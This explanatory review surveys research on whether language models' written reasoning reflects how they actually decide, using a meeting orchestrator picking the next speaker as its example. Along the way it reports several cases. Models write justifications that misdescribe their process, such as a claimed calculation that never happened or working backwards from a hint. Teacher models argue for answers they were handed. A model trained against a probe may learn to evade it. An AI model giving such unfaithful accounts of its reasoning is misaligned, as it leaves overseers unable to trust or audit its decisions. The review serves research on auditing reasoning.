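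The researchers also steered in random directions of the same size. This changed fewer answers than steering in the probe's direction, but still a considerable number. At high strengths, about half of the answers changed, as they would if the models were guessing. The steering also stayed active while the models wrote their final answers, so it may have directly influenced the last word in the non-entailment cases, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge.

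In the one reasoning model tested, GPT-OSS-20B, early probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no more effect than the random directions did. Results from the older models may therefore overstate how much a modern reasoning orchestrator decides in advance.

### Leanings that the reasoning revises

Much larger reasoning models settle on some answers early in their reasoning and others late. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to predict the final answer at each point in the reasoning. These probes combined activity from many tokens, because a linear probe on a single token did barely better than chance.

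On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the beginning, long before another model could predict it from the text. For 215 of these 522 questions, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved at about the same rate as the model that read the text.

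Signs of reconsideration in the text were also more common when the probe was not confident throughout, appearing at 4.5% of steps compared with 2.0% when it was. In a question about Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first leaned towards an answer that would have been right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. The model then wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the probe's prediction and the written answer changed. Someone who relied on the early probe reading would have predicted the wrong answer and called the rest of the trace a performance.

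An orchestrator probably follows different patterns on different turns. If somebody has just asked Ana a question, her name may be decodable immediately and the reasoning may add nothing. On an open turn with several good candidates, the reasoning could have more influence on the choice.

### When an agent's preferred action stops changing

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay between a model settling on an action and announcing it. GPT-OSS-20B moved through a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it reasoned and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers cut each reasoning trace at up to 80 points, made the model choose immediately, and recorded the probability of each move. They defined commitment as the point after which the preferred move never changed.

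Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the trace. In 753 of them, the researchers also found a sentence that announced the final move. Commitment came before that sentence in all but one of these decisions, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

The near-perfect ordering is largely expected, because once a trace has announced a move and mentions no other afterwards, a model forced to choose will almost certainly pick that move. Commitment can therefore hardly come later than the announcement. The length of the gap between them is more informative. For several hundred tokens, the trace reads as if the question were still open, although the model's preference no longer changes.

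The model had not settled on a move before it started reasoning. With no reasoning, the eventual move had an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a random guess among four moves. The preferred move changed six times on average before commitment. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference later changed in 8.9% of cases. Only 37% of decisions reached commitment before any move appeared in the trace as a candidate.

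Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning affected the choice by adding a sentence asserting that the second-best move was correct. In cases where that move was not the eventual choice, the model always switched to it if the eventual move's probability was below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. The written reasoning therefore strongly influenced the action, though less when the eventual move already had a high probability.

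Changing the internal activity worked much less well. Steering towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction of the same size. Yet a probe at the same place could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Because this information might affect the action in a way they did not test, Okcu and colleagues conclude only that these particular edits failed to control it.

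The study is named after the gap between what the model seems to know and what it does. In three cases, the model chose to walk into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly reported that the wall blocked its path. An orchestrator could similarly report, when asked, that Ana has been quiet, but choose a speaker for another reason.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found a similar division in GPT-OSS-20B's mathematical reasoning. Before commitment, the model's intermediate guesses varied, which suggests real uncertainty. Steps after commitment seemed to have no causal influence on the final answer. A sentence about Ana's silence could therefore be part of the decision or come too late to affect it, depending on where it appears in the trace.

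A developer can measure this for an orchestrator without a probe, if the software lets the model continue from an edited trace. The developer would cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, add "Next speaker:", and record the probabilities for Ana, Ben and Cem. If Ana's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8 after the sentence about her silence, that sentence may have contributed to her being chosen. If her probability was already 0.95 and stays there, the sentence probably came too late to affect the choice.

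### The next name or the final choice

A probe's output during the reasoning can also reflect the name the model is about to write rather than the name it will choose. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before a trace first mentioned a wrong candidate, in cases where the correct answer had not yet appeared. They used one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer.

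For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, hardly better than the 18.6% expected from guessing. Just before an orchestrator writes "Ben knows the budget, but Ana has barely spoken", a probe may predict Ben even though Ana will get the turn.

Han and colleagues got a different result when they tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions. Their probes could predict both the next option mentioned and the final answer, but predicted the final answer much better. They could predict the final answer to some extent even before the trace had mentioned any option. The model, the task, the positions in the text and the type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so nobody knows which of these changed the result.

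This objection is weaker against the early tool-call probes, because the next word there begins the reasoning, not the tool call. It matters more for claims that a model has settled on a speaker halfway through a trace. A developer can test such a claim by training a second probe to predict the next name mentioned, then checking whether the first probe still predicts the final choice when that choice differs from the next name.

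### How a model adds 36 and 59

Probes and forced choices can show when a decision forms, but they reveal little about how the model reaches it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attempts to trace the steps themselves. It identifies patterns in the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to recognisable concepts, then maps how these patterns influence one another.

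Researchers found that when a language model added 36 and 59, it used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum's approximate size and the other worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over to the tens.

That explanation is plausible and describes a method that works, but it doesn't match the process the researchers traced. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. The same could be true of an orchestrator, because its training text probably contains many moderators who invite quiet people to speak and explain why, and very few who admit to picking the first name on a list.

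In the same research, Claude's written reasoning sometimes matched its internal activity. When it reasoned about the square root of 0.64, its internal activity contained the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead there.

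The researchers warn that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so they may have missed some steps. At the time, a person also needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the transcript of Ana's meeting would be thousands of words long.

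## A direct test: speaking or staying silent in a group conversation

In *Why2Speak*, Shreya Mendi and Brinnae Bent (2026) studied how an assistant decides whether to speak at a given point in a group conversation. This decision is much closer to an orchestrator's than those in the evidence so far, which comes mostly from quizzes, gambles, medical records and tool calls. Suppose Ben says the budget is due on Friday, and Ana and Cem accept this, but the real deadline is Wednesday. An assistant that reasons before acting might write "they have the wrong date" and then speak up. Mendi and Bent tested whether such reasoning plays any part in the decision.

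### Conversations written around a gap

Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026), in *When2Speak*, used language models to write the conversations, about 16,000 of them, each between two to six people and an AI assistant. They started from questions and answers on the website Yahoo Answers. For each one, GPT-4o-mini invented a group that might discuss the question and picked the kind of gap that the assistant should fill:

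| What the assistant should do | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Draw different views together | 35.7% |
| Supply data | 24.4% |
| Correct a false claim | 17.2% |
| Point to a source | 13.3% |
| Define a concept | 9.3% |

GPT-4-turbo then wrote a conversation of at least 20 exchanges. It was instructed to have the assistant speak one to three times and to put a silence marker after each human turn the assistant didn't answer. Each turn became a test question, with up to eight messages of context. Speaking is the right answer to about 13% of these questions, and in 86.2% of those cases nobody has asked the assistant by name.

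"Right" means only that GPT-4-turbo gave the assistant a line at that point. Because the model was told to stop at three such lines, the data probably also include turns where a remark would have helped but silence counts as correct.

### Scoring a decision that is usually no

An assistant that never speaks would be useless but still right 87% of the time, so Mendi and Bent report two error rates. The false-intervention rate is the share of turns calling for silence on which the assistant speaks, and the missed-intervention rate is the share of turns calling for speech on which it stays silent.

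Their main score, macro-F1, combines the two. It is the average of one F1 score for speaking and another for silence, so the rare decision counts as much as the common one:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly chosen + missed)

The main test had 400 turns, and the published rates are consistent with 38 turns that called for speaking and 362 that called for silence. When Qwen3-8B reasoned first, it spoke on 16 of the 38 and on 84 of the 362. Its F1 score is 32 / (32 + 84 + 22) = 0.23 for speaking and 556 / (556 + 22 + 84) = 0.84 for silence, and the average of the two is 0.536.

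The table gives the same counts for the other versions of the model. The classifier is Qwen3-8B fine-tuned only on correct decisions, without reasoning.

| Version | Spoke when it should (of 38) | Spoke when it should not (of 362) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speaks (for comparison) | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 37 | 358 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 16 | 84 | 0.536 |
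| Classifier without reasoning | 35 | 100 | 0.620 |
| Classifier made to reason | 29 | 226 | 0.367 |

Much of the apparent effect of reasoning on the untrained model depends on the prompt. Without reasoning, the model speaks at nearly every opportunity, but when Nama and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with a prompt that urged restraint and asked for a one-character answer, it stayed silent every time and scored 0.466. Reasoning improved only slightly on that score, or on the score of an assistant that never speaks.

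Reasoning did not reliably help other models either. When Mendi and Bent prompted two OpenAI models to reason, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.462 to 0.501 and GPT-5.1's fell from 0.436 to 0.288.

### Better decisions or a trace to inspect

The classifier makes the best decisions in the table but produces no reasoning trace. If a developer makes it reason, it wrongly speaks on 226 turns instead of 100, so the traces come from a much worse assistant than the one the group would otherwise get. The untrained model produces traces for its own decisions, but it misses 22 of the 38 turns when it should speak. Mendi and Bent call this a trade-off between capability and auditability.

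The comparison is uneven because only the classifier was trained for this task. How fundamental the trade-off is depends on whether training can improve a model that reasons, and two attempts to do this failed.

In the first, they collected traces that Qwen3-8B had written itself and that led to the right decision, then trained it on the decision at the end of each. This avoided teaching the model reasons made up to fit a known answer, but it also meant that the model practised only on cases it could already solve. It kept reasoning on about 99% of turns, but its score fell to 0.455, and fell further when the training examples contained a larger share of speaking turns.

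The second attempt used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight traces for each conversation, and training favoured those that earned more than the group's average reward. If all eight end in the same wrong decision, none is above average and the model learns nothing. At first, about 15 in 16 groups were uniform in this way. More randomness and larger groups cut this to about 3 in 16, but the scores levelled off at the same point. Uniform groups therefore can't fully explain why the scores levelled off, although the check during training used only 60 turns and could easily have missed a small improvement.

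Results from a larger model, Qwen3-30B, give some reason to doubt that the trade-off is general. Training on bare decisions raised its score with reasoning from 0.494 to 0.562, whereas the smaller model's score with reasoning fell. Without reasoning, the trained Qwen3-30B scored 0.713. These figures come from only 200 turns, and nobody has checked whether the larger model's traces are faithful.

### When the decision becomes readable

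The first audit used probes to predict from Qwen3-8B's internal activity whether it would speak or stay silent. Before the model began to reason, the probe had an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the internal activity added almost nothing. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning trace, and rose to 0.976 at the end.

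This is evidence against the idea that the model decides first and then writes a justification. It isn't proof, because a simple probe can miss information encoded in a more complicated form.

The late jump is harder to interpret because, by the end, the trace may well contain a sentence such as "so I should stay silent", and the decision is the next thing the model will write. In Han and colleagues' logic puzzles, a probe identified the final answer 18.2% of the time (chance level) sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and 85.7% of the time one token before. Mendi and Bent's text-only classifier used the conversation but not the trace, so it can't show how much of the 0.976 comes from a conclusion already stated in the trace.

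For the classifier that decides without reasoning, a probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt. The classifier's next token is its decision, so this score doesn't show that it decides unusually early. The 0.997 and the 0.976 were both measured immediately before the model answers, while the 0.664 was measured before the reasoning trace.

### Half a trace against neutral filler

The second audit tested whether the reasoning influences the decision. Mendi and Bent cut each reasoning trace off halfway and made Qwen3-8B decide from the first half, which changed 27.7% of its decisions. On its own, this would be evidence that the model relies heavily on what it writes.

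But neutral filler text of matching length changed 40.3% of decisions. Nearly all the changes in these tests were from silence to speaking, which is what the model does under this prompt when it doesn't reason. Disturbing the trace apparently pushes the model back towards speaking, whatever the trace was about.

The difference between the two figures is more informative. With half of its real reasoning, the model kept 12.6 percentage points more of its original decisions than with filler, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The content of the reasoning therefore had some influence. (The paper describes the filler in one place as replacing only the missing half and in another as replacing the whole trace. The comparison isolates content only in the second case.)

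The first half of the trace preserved decisions even though probes could not yet detect a decision there. These results are compatible because the first half might include the fact that the group has the wrong date, which the model might use to decide only after the halfway point.

The same control matters for an orchestrator. If a developer cuts the orchestrator's reasoning short and the turn moves from Ana to Ben, Ben may be the default choice when that reasoning is disturbed. Running the filler version would show whether he is. Zaman and Srivastava's test, which replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis, leaves the same doubt about why the answers changed.

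### The stated gap and the gap inside the model

In the third audit, GPT-5 read each trace and sorted its stated reason into one of the five kinds of gap. For the untrained model, the stated gap matched the one the conversation was written around in only 37.8% of cases. A mismatched reason can still be faithful, because the model may have misread the conversation and acted on that misreading. Mendi and Bent therefore used another probe to find out which kind of gap the model's internal activity represented.

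This probe identified the intended gap with a balanced accuracy of 0.506 before the reasoning and 0.335 by the end of it. Guessing would give 0.20. Together with the first audit, this suggests that the model represents the kind of situation it is in almost immediately and decides later what to do.

The critical cases are the 89 in which the untrained model stated a different gap from the one in the conversation. Before the reasoning, the probe's answer matched the intended gap in 34.8% of them and the stated gap in 25.8%, a difference that chance could explain. After the reasoning, it matched the intended gap in 20.2% and the stated gap in 40.4%.

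Detecting the stated reason with a probe placed after it doesn't show that the model held that reason, because the model's internal activity carries information about the text it has just written. If an assistant spoke up out of habit and wrote "they need a definition" to justify it, the probe would still find "definition". A probe placed before the reasoning can't pick up the reason from the text, but the model may not have formed a reason by then. Neither probe can show whether the stated reason produced the decision.

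For a version trained for accuracy with reinforcement learning, the probe matched the stated gap in 51.2% of disputed cases both before and after the reasoning. This is an exception to Mendi and Bent's claim that the match largely disappears before the reasoning, though with 84 cases the early figure could be chance.

The five categories are also unreliable. Two people who sorted 120 of the traces agreed on just 38.3% (Cohen's kappa 0.21), so some of the apparent mismatches between stated and intended gaps must come from the sorting.

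### A bonus for depending on the reasoning

If reasoning influences decisions only modestly, training might strengthen that influence. Mendi and Bent tried a reward of 0 for a wrong decision and 1 for a correct one, raised to 1.3 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning trace cut short.

The filler test shows that the model could earn this bonus by depending on the presence of a trace, without relying more on what the trace said. On a turn where silence is correct, a model that stays silent after a full trace and speaks whenever the trace is cut always receives a reward of 1.3, even if the trace is about nothing in particular. The untrained model already tended to behave this way.

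The results fit this explanation. The table shows how many more decisions survived with half the real reasoning than with filler, in percentage points.

| Training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | – | – |
| Reward for accuracy | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Reward for accuracy and dependence | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

No trained version relied on the content of its reasoning more than the untrained one did. Runs with the same reward differed by as much as 18 points, so comparing only one run per reward could have made either reward look better.

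Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *CRoS*, that cutting traces removes information as well as reasoning. They found that rewards based on deleted or corrupted steps could lead models to write less informative traces. Their alternative shuffles the steps without changing their wording, and gives a correct answer a higher reward if shuffling makes that answer less likely.

After Gemma 3 4B was trained this way on puzzles, its traces acknowledged a planted hint in 34.0% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, compared with 20.2% for the best of the other rewards. About two thirds of the influential hints still went unacknowledged. The method also requires several reasoning steps to shuffle, so it can't be applied to a single-step reason such as "Ana has not been heard much."

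The more successful training by Cheah and colleagues rewarded accurate mentions of a cue instead. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest a penalty when a probe can predict the decision with high confidence before the reasoning starts. Mendi and Bent deliberately kept probes out of their rewards. A model trained against a probe may learn to evade it, and the developer then loses an independent check.

### Why tool calls looked decided in advance

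In the tool-call experiments, probes applied before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90, compared with 0.664 here. Differences in testing may explain some of the gap. Esakkiraja and colleagues had no text-only comparison, and one of their two benchmarks took its solvable requests from one collection and its unsolvable ones from another, so a probe could score well on it by telling the collections apart.

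Mendi and Bent found this problem in their data. The speaking examples came from short reconstructed scenes, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary dialogue. When they compared only examples built around the same kind of gap, the early prediction fell close to the text-only level.

The tasks also differ in that a model can tell from the request whether a volume control can play a song, but has to judge whether a remark would help a group. The early predictions of Cox and colleagues were likewise weakest on the task where reasoning helped most.

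The choice of model is a less likely cause, because one of the tool-call models, Qwen3-4B, belongs to the same family as Qwen3-8B. Still, training can matter. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) reports that models trained on another model's reasoning often revised their predictions after reasoning, while other kinds of model did so less. It also reports that some reasoning traces influenced the answer but misdescribed how the model reached it, so deciding after reasoning doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is faithful.

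The 0.664 figure comes from three-line excerpts. When Mendi and Bent repeated the test on full conversations, they found a modest early signal beyond what the text alone could predict. An orchestrator that reads a whole meeting may therefore lean towards a speaker earlier than their main result suggests. A probe trained on the excerpts performed near chance on full conversations, so a developer would have to train one on transcripts like those the orchestrator will see.

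### Reasons borrowed from a teacher

Another way to get good decisions and reasons is to train a model on reasons written by a stronger one. In *Speak or Stay Silent*, Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026) did this with about 120,000 decision points from workplace meetings, company earnings calls and the television comedy *Friends*. At each pause, a model plays one participant and decides whether to speak. The decision is correct if it matches what that participant did next.

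Given each example and its right answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated a one-sentence justification. Smaller models were then trained to generate such a sentence before deciding whether to speak. On *Friends*, this training gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of 70.8%, compared with 63.6% when it was trained on decisions alone.

Balanced accuracy, which gives speaking and silence equal weight, rose only from 66.6% to 68.5%. By a rough calculation from the published scores, correct silences rose from about 52% to 80%, but correct decisions to speak fell from about 81% to 57%. The sentences mostly made the model quieter, which helps in a test where silence is the more common answer.

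In one published example, Chandler tells Joey to hurry up and understand something, and Joey gasps. The correct answer for Joey is silence, because Chandler also has the next line. Gemini's justification acknowledges that Joey is taking part and that the remark is meant for him, then adds that he does not take the next turn. This restates the outcome as a reason, so neither Joey nor a model that has to decide without knowing what comes next could use it to decide.

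Other work suggests that this is a general risk. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes a test that gives the teacher model a wrong answer to see whether it argues for it. In one trace, a teacher given A instead of the correct answer, C, explained why A was right and ruled out the other options. The student model also learns to argue backwards from an answer, even though it isn't given one when it is used. *JPO* (2026), on predicting criminal judgments, reports that teacher models also started from the verdict. After the researchers required the teacher to reason forwards from the case, the student's predictions more often changed in the legally expected direction when the case changed.

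*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It found that the reasons teachers wrote with the answer were very similar in meaning to those they wrote without it, but it compared only cases that the teacher got right unaided. Such cases are less common in turn-taking. On *Friends*, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 60.5% without training, and three people who tried a sample scored between 60% and 66%. A teacher given the answer must therefore often have been justifying a decision that it would not have made.

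Such a model's reasons are therefore modelled on Gemini's guesses about why a scriptwriter did or didn't give somebody a line. They could still be faithful to the smaller model's decisions, because it writes the reason before deciding and may rely on it. Bhagtani and colleagues did not test this, and the filler control would be a good first test.

### From one assistant to three candidates

*Why2Speak* is the closest existing test of the reasons an orchestrator gives, but it differs from Ana's meeting in important ways. GPT-4-turbo wrote the conversations with instructions to include a clear trigger for each remark, and remarks in real meetings rarely have such clear triggers. The model being tested also decided only whether to speak or stay silent, rather than choosing among several candidates for the turn. Only Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, went through all three audits.

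The filler control would also work for a choice among several people, and might reveal more there. Suppose a developer runs an orchestrator on 100 transcripts. Keeping only the first half of the reasoning changes 30 of its choices, and replacing the reasoning with filler changes 45, so the content of the first half accounts for about 15. Suppose also that the orchestrator picks the first person on the list 40 times with full reasoning and 70 times with filler. It would then be defaulting to list order when it lacks the reasoning, and the developer should check whether list order also decides close calls when the reasoning is intact.

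Probes for a yes-or-no decision could also work on an orchestrator that considered each participant separately, as Bhagtani and colleagues' models do. It might decide that Ana should speak because she has been quiet, and that Cem should speak because he knows the figures. Both reasons could pass every audit in this section, and the developer would still not know why the orchestrator chose Ana to go first.
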